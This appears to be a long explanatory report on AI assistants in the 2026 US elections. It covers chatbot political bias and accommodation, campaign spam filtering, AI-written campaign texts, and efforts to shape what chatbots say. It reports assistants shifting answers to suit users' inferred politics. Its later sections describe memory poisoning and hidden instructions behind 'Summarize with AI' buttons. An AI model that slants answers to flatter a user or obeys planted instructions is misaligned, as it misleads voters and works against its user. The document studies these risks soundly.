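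GPT answered nearly everyone who asked about abortion, which fits the aim of putting no topic off limits. But an assistant that is objective by default should not move from 8.4 to 4.8 because of who is asking unless the user has requested a particular perspective, and none of the scripted users had.

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, its equivalent of the Model Spec, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on them. The company had already described its aim as "political even-handedness," which Fortune (2025) reported as treating competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. Claude's high refusal rate in Timoneda's study is largely what these rules would produce, but its greater readiness to answer strong conservatives is harder to reconcile with them.

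Both companies also test their models for political bias. OpenAI's test uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each question phrased five ways, from liberal to conservative. It checks for five kinds of bias, including one-sided selection and, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Tests Political Bias In ChatGPT*, dismissing or amplifying the user's view. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 generally stayed neutral on balanced or mildly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal prompts produced more bias than strongly conservative ones.

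Anthropic gives a model pairs of prompts that ask for opposing positions and checks whether it handles both equally well. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* lists the results from November 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 97%, which is mildly reassuring given that the test is Anthropic's own. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, and GPT-5 and Llama 4 scored lower.

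Each of these tests varies the prompt and uses a single exchange. OpenAI's test can catch some accommodation, because a charged question reveals something about the person who asks it. But neither test measures how the answer to the same question changes with what the system has learned about the user's politics, either earlier in the conversation or from its memory. Suppose one assistant gives everyone a balanced 5 on the abortion scale, and another gives liberals an 8 and conservatives a 2. If the tester reveals nothing about their politics, the second assistant may also give a 5 and look identical to the first. The tester would have to keep the question the same and vary the user's politics to tell them apart.

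Timoneda points out that neither the Model Spec nor Anthropic's post on even-handedness explains how a system should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. Timoneda wants companies to report how many users a system answers, how its willingness to answer and its position change with the user's politics, and what its refusals convey. With each release, companies could publish these figures for a contested topic, a settled one and a trivial one.

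### When partisans choose different assistants

Users can also change the assistants. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) describe a "centrifugal alignment spiral". People with different politics choose different assistants, and each company trains its assistant on feedback from its own users. The assistants then diverge politically, which gives people more reason to choose the one that suits them.

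The evidence for the first step comes from a companion experiment in which 1,884 Americans evaluated the output of four AI systems and later chose one for a task that paid for accurate answers. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was about 10 percentage points in the first task and 20 points in the paid one. 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before.

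In the second step, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical open models on simulated feedback. One copy learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse. They used survey data to determine which answers each party's supporters would prefer, and tested the copies on 160 new questions that divide the parties. The two copies chose different answers on 41% of the questions for a small Qwen model, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. In all five runs with each model, the average difference went in the expected political direction. Qwen's copies also differed on subjects absent from the training, but the other two models' copies did so less consistently.

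These figures come from a deliberately strong test. With gentler training, the Qwen and Mistral copies differed on only 3% to 4% of questions. No assistant is known to have an audience as lopsided as 90 to 10, and multiple-choice answers are a small part of what people ask for.

Törnberg and colleagues then simulated the whole process with 5,000 users and four assistants, each with a political position between −1 (left) and 1 (right). In every round, users tend to choose an assistant close to their own position. Each assistant then updates its position z according to

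new z = z + η(f − z) − λz

where f is the average feedback from its users, η is how strongly it responds to them, and λ is how strongly its developer pulls it back to the center. The main simulation sets η at 0.05 and λ at 0.01.

A simpler case with two assistants, at −0.05 and 0.05, shows when the spiral starts. Half of the users are at −0.4 and half at 0.4, and a number, α, sets how much they care about political fit. If α is 4, about 60% of left-wing users and 40% of right-wing users choose the left-leaning assistant. Its audience averages about −0.08, which is further left than the assistant, so it moves left, to about −0.051. The other assistant moves right by the same amount. Over many rounds they drift apart until they settle near −0.26 and 0.26. If α is 2, the left-leaning assistant's audience averages only −0.04, which is closer to the center than the assistant, so the gap between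 the two assistants closes.

The spiral therefore depends on how much people care about political fit, which the companion experiment doesn't settle. Its results are compatible with values of α from about 1 to 4, depending on how different the assistants seemed to participants, and the main simulation uses 4, the top of that range. Törnberg and colleagues don't predict that assistants will drift apart, and their scenarios fall on both sides of the threshold. They also haven't tested whether people would notice the differences that such training creates and switch assistants because of them.

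Companies could weaken the process by pooling feedback. In a small experiment with another Qwen model, the two copies differed on 32% of questions with separate feedback, 17% when half the feedback came from the general population, and 4% when all of it did. But pooling within one company would not affect the assistants of competitors with different customers. Someone would also have to decide whose preferences to include and how much weight to give minorities.

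Accommodation could slow the spiral, because a Republican has less reason to leave an assistant that already gives Republicans the answers they like. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on feedback that named the user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on 19% to 24% of new questions, and Qwen did on 3% to 4%. They ran this test once per model, so the difference between the models is uncertain. With accommodation, the voter and her neighbor could use the same assistant and still read different accounts of the audit. They could also choose separate assistants, each of which then adjusts its answers further.

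## Screening campaign calls, texts and emails

The voter's assistant told her that nine campaign messages needed no reply. Her email service and phone had sorted her messages before the assistant read them, and may have put other campaign messages in folders she never opens. Both filters rely mainly on the sender's reputation, other users' complaints, her contact list and, more recently, estimates of what matters to her.

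An email service can check a sender without reading the message. According to a Federal Election Commission ruling, *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2023), Google said Gmail's filter considers the sender's internet address and domain, whether bulk senders have proved which domain their mail comes from, and how users respond. Under Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts must also avoid unsolicited mail and make it easy to unsubscribe.

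Spam filters learn from complaints. If thousands of people mark a campaign's emails as spam, the next one may go to a voter's spam folder even if she has never complained. Phones can instead check whether a sender is in her contacts or has exchanged messages with her before.

After spam filtering, Gmail's AI Inbox adds a briefing on the user's mail, which has to leave out many legitimate messages. A campaign's email can therefore reach the inbox but be missing from the briefing because the system predicts that the user won't care about it.

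### Hiding wanted messages and passing unwanted ones

A filter can err by hiding a message the user wanted or by letting through one she didn't. Suppose 100 campaign messages arrive in a week, and she would want to see 20 of them.

| | Hidden | Shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Unwanted | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

This filter hides 10% of the messages she wants and shows her 10% of the ones she doesn't. She wants 69% of the messages she now sees, up from 20%. But she would have to look through 74 hidden messages to find the two she wanted, and she gets no sign that those two are there.

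Hiding a message the user wants can do more harm than letting through one she doesn't. She can delete an extra appeal for money in a second, but if the filter hides an invitation to the only candidate forum in her county, she may not find out until the event is over. A company can make its filter more lenient so that it hides fewer wanted messages, but it will then usually let through more unwanted ones.

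An overall error rate can conceal a difference between parties. Suppose two parties have 100,000 supporters each, and every supporter wants 20 messages from their own party. If a filter wrongly hides 5% of the first party's wanted messages and 15% of the second's, its overall error rate is 10%. Each supporter of the first party misses one message and each supporter of the second misses three, for totals of 100,000 and 300,000.

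The share of a party's mail that goes to spam doesn't reveal this difference. Suppose recipients want 60 of one party's 100 messages but only 20 of the other's, and the filter hides 10% of wanted messages and lets through 10% of unwanted ones for both parties. It hides 42 of the first party's messages and 74 of the second's. The second party could complain that the filter hides far more of its mail, even though its supporters lose only two wanted messages while the first party's supporters lose six.

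### The Gmail dispute

The long dispute between Republicans and Google began with similarly ambiguous figures. Before the 2020 election, computer scientists at North Carolina State University opened 102 email accounts, 34 each at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and signed them up for mail from 236 presidential, Senate and House campaigns. The accounts received 318,108 emails from July to November, according to *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022).

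In accounts that the researchers left untouched, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican emails as spam and 8.2% of Democratic ones. Outlook and Yahoo marked Democratic emails as spam at higher rates than Republican ones, Outlook by 95.8% to 75.4% and Yahoo by 14.2 percentage points.

Iqbal and colleagues then compared emails from the two parties that had similar topics or similar features, such as length, number of links and use of capital letters. Gmail's gap stayed above 40 percentage points, so differences in the text don't fully explain it. The comparison did not account for how often other users had complained about each campaign, because the researchers couldn't observe this.

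The researchers also tested whether users could change the filter's behavior. Reading every email had almost no effect. When they repeatedly moved everything from the spam folder to the inbox, Gmail's spam rate fell to about 5% for Republican emails and zero for Democratic ones. The rates for Outlook and Yahoo hardly changed. Each test used only four accounts per service, but the Gmail result suggests that its filter adapts strongly when users correct it. Few people correct it, because they rarely open the spam folder.

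Iqbal and colleagues wrote that they had no reason to believe the companies had created these biases deliberately. They suggested that the filters might have learned them from voters who marked some campaigns' mail as spam. One of the researchers, Muhammad Shahzad, later disputed Republican claims that the paper had shown an attempt to influence elections, according to MediaPost's *Study Authors Deny GOP Claims of Gmail Bias Again*.

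The study also can't show how many wanted messages each party's supporters lost, because the accounts had no real readers. People who gave a campaign their address once may not want five emails a day from it, though if signing up counts as wanting every email, Gmail made a very large error. To measure that loss, researchers would have to ask supporters of both parties which of their hidden messages they wanted.

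Three Republican committees cited the study in a complaint to the FEC in April 2022, arguing that Gmail's filter amounted to an illegal corporate contribution to Joe Biden's campaign and other Democrats. The FEC dismissed the complaint in January 2023 because a contribution must be made to influence an election, and it accepted that Google filtered spam for commercial reasons. It noted that Google had not explained the gap between the parties in any detail, but it could decide the case on Google's motive without ruling on whether the filter was fair.

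Google ran a pilot program for campaign email from September 2022 to January 2023, according to its *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation*. Participants' mail skipped the ordinary spam detection, and Gmail asked users at the first message whether they wanted to keep receiving mail from that sender, according to CaptainDNS's *Gmail verifies the sender, not the desire to receive those emails* (2026). Google said the Republican National Committee (RNC) had not signed up. In October 2022 the RNC sued Google, alleging that Gmail had sent its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September.

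Google replied that many users had been marking the RNC's emails as spam. A district court dismissed the suit, and while the RNC's appeal was pending, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took up the same complaint. In a letter of August 28, 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warned the head of Google's parent company that partisan filtering could be an unfair or deceptive practice (FTC, 2025). He relied on news reports and public comments, including a report that Gmail had flagged links to WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform, as suspicious. He based his argument on consumers' right to hear from candidates they had chosen, so it concerned only the first error, hiding wanted messages.

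Calvert (2025), in *Spam Filtering, Government Jawboning, and Synergies Between Litigation and Regulation*, objected that the letter was government pressure on a private company's protected decisions about speech. The objection is strong because the agency threatened an investigation during a lawsuit on the same subject. If officials can punish a company for hiding one party's mail, the company may let more of that party's unwanted mail through to be safe.

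The RNC lost its appeal in January 2026. In *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), three Ninth Circuit judges rejected the argument that Google had violated California's rules for common carriers, businesses that transport people, goods or messages for the public. Filtering is a service Google provides to its users, and the RNC was not one. The judges also feared that a legal duty to protect senders would discourage useful spam filtering. They did not rule on whether the filter was biased, and their decision sets no precedent. The law professor Goldman (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* that the evidence of partisan bias was never credible and that Republican emails may simply have looked more like spam.

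Google opened a new Verified Sender Program on September 8, 2026, eight weeks before the midterm elections. Committees must register with an election authority and pass identity checks, according to *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*, an article in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections. They can break the rules if their spam rate reaches 0.3% over 14 days, which is 300 complaints for a committee whose emails reach 100,000 inboxes.

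Accounts differ on what a committee gets in return. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026) describes a way for campaigns to bypass the spam filter more easily. Cocito (2026), in *Gmail Verified Sender Program*, written for the campaign software company NGP VAN, denies that the program bypasses the filter or guarantees a place in the inbox. CaptainDNS takes a position in between. Google promises no exemption in its documents, but it says that suspended senders return to standard filtering, which implies that active members are treated somewhat differently.

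Republicans mostly welcomed the program, but the Democratic strategist Kenneth Pennington called it a "VIP lane" that would flood users with spam. Some Democrats feared that it would help political action committees that spend little of their donations on campaigns. In the example of 100 messages, if more lenient treatment halved the number of both wanted and unwanted messages in the voter's spam folder, she would get one more message she wanted and 36 more she didn't in her inbox.

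The complaint limit may keep the worst senders out, but a widely disliked sender can still have a low spam rate. CaptainDNS points out that Google's rate counts complaints only about messages that reached the inboxes of engaged users. Mail that Gmail has already hidden draws no complaints.

### Text messages and iOS 26

Republican fundraisers also worried about Apple's iOS 26, the iPhone software released in September 2025. Its Screen Unknown Senders setting moves texts from unknown numbers to a separate list. Apple's *View conversations from unknown senders in Messages on your iPhone* explains that the setting is off by default. It turns on automatically only for people who already used a similar filter in iOS 18. Users can allow notifications for time-sensitive messages, which then appear in the main list for eight hours. A separate spam filter is on by default. The phone can also ask unknown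 callers for their name and reason for calling before the user decides whether to answer.

In July 2025, before the release, the National Republican Senatorial Committee predicted in a memo that the change would cost it more than $25 million and Republicans as a whole more than $500 million. Campaigns & Elections' *NRSC* quotes the committee's reasoning that about 70% of small donations come through texts and that 60% of US mobile devices are iPhones. If small donors are as likely as other people to have an iPhone, about 42% of small donations come through texts to iPhones. The memo described every political message as going to the hidden folder, but only users who turn on the setting stop seeing those texts in their main list.

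Later reports were much less alarming. Switchboard's *iOS 26 is Live* (2025), published by a texting company two days after the release, found no sign that political texts were going to spam and predicted little effect on their performance. Six months later, Campaigns & Elections' *What iOS 26 Actually Means for Campaign Calls and Texts* cited data from dozens of campaigns and called phones one of the most effective ways to reach voters. Businesses that sell texting have a reason to reassure their customers, so this evidence isn't conclusive. Still, the forecast depended on a setting that most people would have had to find and turn on.

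Campaigns also found ways around the filter. Campaigns & Elections' *iOS 26 is Out Next Week* reports that WinRed began offering donors a digital contact card, which would make the sender a known contact. Campaigns could also have volunteers text their own friends. Apple doesn't filter anyone the user has answered at least three times, so campaigns have a reason to start conversations, and AI lowers the cost of holding them.

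### Campaign texts written by AI

During the 2026 midterms, some campaigns used AI systems to text voters. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* describes the usual process. A person writes and sends the first message, which might contain one sentence, an introduction and a question. If the voter replies, a language model takes over, answers her questions and records what she cares about, which the campaign can use in later messages.

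Convos, a company that sells such a system, advertises replies within 30 seconds in any language. It worked with ten campaigns in 2025. By July, it had about half of the 100 campaigns it was aiming for in 2026. Another company, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Its partner Marty Santalucia said that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. By his figures, 0.5–2% of the people contacted exchange that many texts, which could still be thousands of people in a congressional district.

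Even some skeptics of AI adopted the method. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that he was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted more voters to feel that someone had listened to them. A small campaign can't hire enough staff to answer every question about schools or taxes, so a chatbot may be a voter's only chance to ask one.

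Critics in the texting industry worry about deception and mistakes. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, told NPR that campaigns should immediately tell voters when they are talking to a persuasive bot. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, a progressive texting company, pointed out that users can lead a chatbot to say horrific things in a candidate's voice. North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose in the first message that they are using a virtual assistant. Elsewhere, voters may believe they are texting a volunteer or the candidate.

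*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found that disclosure has drawbacks for campaigns. The study surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. The study randomly varied whether the description said they would talk to a human or an AI chatbot, and whether it said the aim was to inform or to persuade. Participants then rated the outreach on scales from 1 to 7.

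| Outcome | AI rather than human, US / UK | Persuasion rather than information, US / UK |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 0.02 / −0.03 (not significant) | −0.18 (not significant) / −0.23 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 / −0.55 | −0.50 / −0.57 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | +0.19 / +0.27 | +0.87 / +0.79 |
| Perceived positive impact | −0.44 / −0.31 | −0.30 / −0.31 |
| Plans to avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 / +0.50 | +0.42 / +0.56 |
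| Negative view of the organization | +0.55 / +0.48 | +0.38 / +0.40 |

People disapproved of AI outreach but were no less willing to take part in it, so a campaign that measures only its response rate could miss the damage to its reputation. Average willingness was low in both the US (3.58) and the UK (3.80), so it may have had little room to fall.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected people to dislike AI more when it tried to persuade them, but found no such effect in the United States. In the United Kingdom, using AI made less difference to several ratings when the outreach was persuasive, perhaps because people already disliked persuasion so much. So campaigns may lose the most goodwill by automating conversations that only offer information. British participants who usually avoid political conversations reacted more favorably to AI, relative to a human, when asked whether they would take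 part. Some people may find it easier to question a machine.

The experiment measured reactions to a description, so it can't show how people behave when a text arrives. Every campaign in it also opposed the participant's view on an issue they cared about. A voter might react differently to a bot from a candidate she supports that told her where to pick up a yard sign.

### The right to refuse

Campaigns have a legitimate interest in reaching voters, and voters can benefit from hearing from them. A challenger with no press coverage may have few other ways to tell people she is running. But a person who misses a campaign's text can still vote, so the Republican committee's spokesperson exaggerated in calling Apple's filter "voter disenfranchisement."

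A recipient who has refused further messages has the stronger claim. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let people order a company to stop sending them mail after receiving an advertisement they considered sexually provocative. Mail-order businesses argued that the law violated their freedom of speech. The court replied that a mailer's right to communicate "must stop at the mailbox of an unreceptive addressee," and that nobody may press even good ideas on an unwilling recipient. Householders, not officials, decided what was provocative, and they could object even to a dry goods catalog.

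*Rowan* concerned commercial advertising and a government order, so it doesn't decide what a private company may do with campaign emails. But its reasoning helps to separate two situations that people often confuse in the Gmail dispute. The householder refused more mail after receiving some from the sender. A voter who tells her assistant to block a campaign has made the same choice, and the campaign has no good complaint against her or the assistant. She hasn't made that choice if a filter hides a campaign's first email because other people complained.

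In that second situation, a campaign can reasonably ask for one chance to reach her. Gmail's 2022 pilot offered roughly this by asking users at the first message whether they wanted more. This would still burden her if hundreds of committees each used their one chance in October. Josh Nelson, who runs a progressive advertising platform, told Campaigns & Elections that campaigns should follow the same rules as other bulk senders and write only to people who signed up. That would protect recipients well but favor candidates who already have long mailing lists.

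Rival campaigns can also ask that a default filter judge them by the same standard. Checking whether the filter hides a similar share of each party's wanted messages is a better test of this than comparing spam rates, since one party may send more mail that its recipients dislike. A company could estimate these shares by showing volunteers a random sample of their hidden campaign mail and asking which messages they would have wanted to see.

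### When the assistant reads, answers or declines

An assistant that reads the voter's messages can improve on these filters because it can distinguish between messages from the same sender. It could hide a candidate's repeated appeals for money but keep her invitation to a town hall. But it can also summarize a message misleadingly, which a spam filter can't do. For example, it might shorten "early voting ends Friday" to "the campaign urges you to vote," which leaves out the deadline. A message may also contain text written to manipulate the assistant.

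How an assistant handles unwanted email could also affect other people's mail. If 1% of a committee's 100,000 recipients had assistants that reported the same email as spam, they would produce 1,000 complaints, more than three times Google's limit, even if no person had complained. If the assistants deleted the email instead, the committee might look more popular than it is. Email services would need to know whether a complaint came from a person or from software guessing what its user wants.

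Answering a text carries more risk than hiding it. A reply confirms that someone uses the number, and a campaign's bot may record the answer as the voter's opinion. If her assistant politely writes that housing is important to her, she may receive housing appeals for the rest of the year. On an iPhone, a third reply would also exempt the sender from filtering. The disclosure rules in North Dakota and California apply to campaigns, so a volunteer might not know that software is replying for the voter. Two software agents could also end up texting each other. The assistant should ask her before it answers a campaign for the first time, and it shouldn't state a political view that she hasn't told it to share.

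Declining future messages can be the most lasting action an assistant takes. If it wrongly unsubscribes a voter, she loses every later email from that sender and has no folder in which to find them, whereas a filter that wrongly hides one email affects only that email. *Rowan* supports an assistant that carries out a refusal the voter has actually made, but offers much less support to one that infers a refusal because she ignored three emails during a busy week.

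An assistant can hide messages on weaker evidence if its user can easily reverse the decision. It could keep the originals for a month and list their senders in the notice of held-back items at the end of her digest. She could then restore the messages from a candidate she wanted to hear from without reading the other appeals.

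## How campaigns try to influence the assistant

A campaign whose emails go to spam can still reach the voter through her assistant. When she asks about housing, the assistant searches the web and writes an answer from several pages, so the campaign can try to change what it reads. Suppose her candidate's staff respond to the audit with a page called "How many homes has he built?" that gives the answer as 4,000 and never mentions the auditor. If the assistant relies on that page, it repeats the campaign's number to the voter in its own words.

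A campaign could also pay for a mention on a site the assistant relies on, plant a note in the assistant's memory, or hide instructions in something the assistant reads.

| Route | What the campaign needs | What the voter sees | Compared with ordinary advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public material | A website and someone to write for it | An answer that may cite the campaign's page | Much like a leaflet, if the answer names the author |
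| Paid placement | Money and a willing publisher | A citation to a site she knows | Like an advertisement, but the label may disappear |
| Planted memory | One click from her, and an assistant that saves notes without asking | An ordinary answer, then later ones with a slant | Different in kind, because it changes her assistant without offering her an argument |
| Hidden instructions | A page or message that the assistant will read | An answer or action with no visible cause | Different in kind, because the text passes for an instruction from her |

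### Pages written for chatbots

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means publishing and placing material so that AI systems will cite it and repeat its message. It builds on search engine optimization, because chatbots run ordinary searches before they answer. Jordan Haines, chief technology officer of Run for Something, a progressive group that recruits candidates, said in WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) that a page must first appear in the search results, and that its content then matters because the chatbot uses it to assemble a coherent account of the race. Campaigns have responded with question-and-answer pages and longer policy statements.

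Haines's team built CampSight, a tool that shows candidates what chatbots tell voters about them and suggests changes. The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes how Dustin Lloyd used it in a Democratic primary for Missouri's legislature. A chatbot had recommended his opponent, citing her focus on small businesses. Lloyd had the same focus, so he published a question-and-answer page about himself, and the chatbot then leaned toward him.

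Lloyd's second answer might have differed from the first even if he had changed nothing. EconoTimes' *Visigent Proposal Targets AI Chatbot Answers in Massachusetts Race* (2026) summarizes a study by the Center for Campaign Innovation of 3,816 chatbot answers about 161 candidates for Congress. When the researchers asked the same chatbot a question twice, the two answers were equally favorable to the candidate only 66% of the time.

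In the same study, 55% of answers cited campaign websites, but these sites made up only 15% of all citations, half the share of the regional press. Answers that cited a candidate's own site were no more favorable than the rest. The sites may still have an effect, since chatbots may rely on them most for obscure candidates who would otherwise get even weaker answers. An answer can also adopt a campaign's framing without praising the candidate.

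Chatbots repeat some campaign wording. Caucus AI, a company that tracks what chatbots tell voters, asked three of them about Mary Peltola, a Senate candidate in Alaska, and all three repeated her slogan, "Fish. Family. Freedom." In another of the company's tests, new text on Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answer within about 12 minutes. A smear could appear just as quickly, and a voter might see it before an editor removed it from Wikipedia. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports that Senator Jon Ossoff's clear, well-annotated issue pages earned him more chatbot citations than his opponent in Georgia.

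Haines told Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them, though his organization offers a tool for exercising that control. Beth Simone Noveck, a professor at Northeastern University, told The Straits Times that the models change too unpredictably for anyone to control the process easily. The results from asking chatbots the same questions repeatedly support her view, at least when it comes to controlling any single answer.

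Most of what campaigns do to influence the assistant is ordinary advocacy. A campaign may put its best case on its own website, where voters know whose case it is. The assistant might drop the attribution and write "he has built 4,000 homes" instead of "his campaign says he has built 4,000 homes," but that would be the assistant's error. The campaign is more at fault if it spreads the claim over many sites that look independent, because an assistant that compares them will find agreement that the campaign created.

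### The Minogue proposal

In October 2026, Reuters described a strategy deck that Visigent, a firm in Austin, Texas, had written for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. According to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the aim was to have chatbots present Minogue as the preferred choice on key issues. The deck proposed that the campaign:

- create hundreds of policy pages and citations, in a form that suits AI systems, across the sites that chatbots often cite
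- buy placements on established websites that language models already cite
- produce content for YouTube and for Reddit, which the deck called "disproportionately weighted in retrieval"
- track how the major chatbots answered political questions, and keep changing the content until the answers reflected Minogue's platform.

EconoTimes reports that Visigent's fees for political work start at $5,000 a month and can reach $50,000 with paid media, placements and influencers. The deck also listed a possible success fee of $200,000. It measured success by "AI recommendation share," or how often chatbots include the candidate in their answers.

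Reuters did not report that Minogue's campaign carried out the plan, and the campaign did not respond to Reuters's questions. The deck shows what consultants are selling but not whether it works.

The last step in the deck could make a useless method look successful. Suppose a chatbot names Minogue as the best candidate on taxes in 30% of its answers, whatever his campaign does. A consultant who asks once after each round of edits has an 83% chance of getting the desired answer at least once in five rounds (1 − 0.7⁵). If the consultant stops when that answer appears, the last edit will seem to have caused it. To find a real effect, the consultant would have to ask many times before and after the edits, and do the same for a similar candidate whose pages didn't change.

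CampSight sells small campaigns a simpler service for $9 to $250 a month, according to *为成“首选”，美政治候选人为AI模型精心设计竞选信息* (尧, 2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters story. A school board candidate whom no newspaper covers could afford that. Haines also told Reuters that when the project began, his team saw claims from Reddit appear in AI answers the next day. He had feared much worse for 2026, but he thinks the models have become quite good at recognizing unreliable material.

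### Paid placement and forecasts of spending

A newspaper reader can see the word "sponsored" above an advertisement. An assistant may cite the newspaper but leave out that word, giving a paid claim the newspaper's credibility. This separates paid placement from ordinary advertising, and it can happen even if the campaign and the newspaper label the item properly.

*Marketing to the machines* (Purcell, 2026) cites a Press Gazette report that Time and Axios now sell their prominence in AI answers to companies as an advertising product. Time is also building a data product for AI systems that it won't publish on the web. Purcell, who co-founded the publisher Man of Many, thinks this is the wrong strategy and dismisses most of the generative engine optimization (GEO) industry as old tricks under a new name. If a campaign bought space in an unpublished data product like Time's, voters could not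 check the source because it would have no public page.

Some political ad buyers expect advertising aimed at AI agents to become a very large market. At a conference in Washington in January 2026, a moderator asked three of them what share of political media spending would target AI agents by 2032. The lowest answer was 25%, according to MediaPost's *Political Buyers Even More Bullish On Spending To Reach Bots* (2026). Tyler Goldberg of the agency Assembly said 40%, or $8 billion of the $20 billion he expects campaigns to spend in that election cycle. The average, including the moderator's own guess, was 56%, so the moderator and the third buyer must have averaged about 80%.

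These are the opinions of four panelists who work in the business that would handle the money. Rob Flaherty, deputy manager of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, was more cautious, telling NOTUS that he expects language models to matter more in politics than skeptics think but less than enthusiasts do.

### Open party sites and closed newspapers in Japan

A party may influence assistants by leaving its website open to them while newspapers close theirs. For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI during the last week of Japan's February 2026 election campaign. They prompted the models in Japanese to search the web and pick one of eleven parties for the vote in which people choose a party rather than a candidate.

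The profiles varied by gender, region and whether the voter lived in a city or the countryside. Most also listed one of twelve issues as the voter's top priority and included a left-leaning or right-leaning position on it. A control group of profiles included no opinion.

Voters' opinions affected recommendations far more than their demographics did. A voter who wanted to amend the constitution was 50 to 68 percentage points more likely than the control group to get a recommendation for the governing Liberal Democratic Party. A voter who opposed amendment was 37 to 98 points more likely to get one for the Japanese Communist Party. Gender, the strongest demographic factor, changed recommendations for the governing party by at most 7 points. When voters gave no opinion, no model recommended the Communists in more than 7.3% of its answers.

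The Communists' positions don't explain why the models chose them so often. On every issue where the party leans left, at least one other party holds the same position. In a newspaper's questionnaire, the Communists took neither side on closer relations with China, while two other parties clearly favored closer relations. Yet a voter who wanted closer relations was more likely to get a Communist recommendation, by 60 percentage points from GPT-5 Mini and 42 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. When a voter's priority was cutting the sales tax on food, however, recommendations for the Communists rose by 6 points at most.

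Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which sources the models could access. The Communist Party publishes its newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, on an open website, while Japan's newspaper association says major papers have put up technical barriers to AI crawlers. Party websites, mainly the Communists', were the leading type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, compared with 13% for national newspapers. When the researchers asked models to sort web addresses into news and public relations, the models often put *Akahata* under news, an understandable mistake because the site has a masthead, news reports and signed editorials.

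The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The two versions of Grok had the largest swing toward the Communists, even though the barriers had not kept them out of newspapers, which they cited more than any other type of source. The pattern persisted when Miyazaki and Hall repeated the test after the election with web search turned off, though it became much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini. Four stronger models, tested in March, also favored the Communists for left-leaning voters. Three of them did so about equally with and without search, and the fourth refused nearly every question without it. The models may have absorbed the same open pages during training, or they may associate left-wing views with a long-established party. An experiment would have to block and unblock the same sources to tell these explanations apart.

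The study also doesn't show that the party wrote its pages for AI systems or that anyone voted differently. Its results don't carry over to other countries. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) found that, in Germany, a language model was much more likely than an expert model to recommend the far-right AfD and rarely recommended the left-wing parties Die Linke or BSW.

### Propaganda written for AI systems

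Governments can flood the open web too. The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, publishes millions of articles a year but attracts few human readers, so researchers suspect that AI systems are part of the intended audience. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots and reported in March 2025 that they repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

A study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* disputed this later that year. It tested four chatbots and found disinformation in only 5% of answers. About 8% of answers referred to Pravda sites, and most of those included a warning that the claims were unverified or disputed. Part of the difference comes from the questions. NewsGuard had picked false stories that the network was spreading, and some of its prompts assumed the story was true or asked for an article based on it. NewsGuard's figure is therefore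 a better guide to how chatbots handle loaded questions than to what an ordinary voter will read.

The critics argued that chatbots cite such sites mainly when they find little else on a subject. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* describes a similar analysis, in which propaganda fills "data voids" left by thin reporting. If this is right, a voter runs a greater risk of getting propaganda when she asks about an obscure claim than when she asks broadly about the war in Ukraine. A sheriff's race without local coverage leaves the same kind of gap, which a domestic campaign could fill with a few pages.

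State media also reach users openly. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports on a study by the company Forum AI, in which four chatbots cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT and China's Global Times in 35% of answers about foreign policy. ChatGPT did so most often, at 51%. An answer can cite state media without repeating a falsehood, and one about China's position may reasonably quote Chinese state media, but voters need to know who owns the outlet, which a link alone doesn't show.

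### Planted memories and hidden instructions

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were trying to plant entries in assistants' memories. According to CJR, the companies had put hidden prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, instructing assistants to remember them as trusted sources or recommend their products first. Microsoft found more than fifty such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These are counts of attempts, so they don't measure how many assistants stored the entries or changed their later answers.

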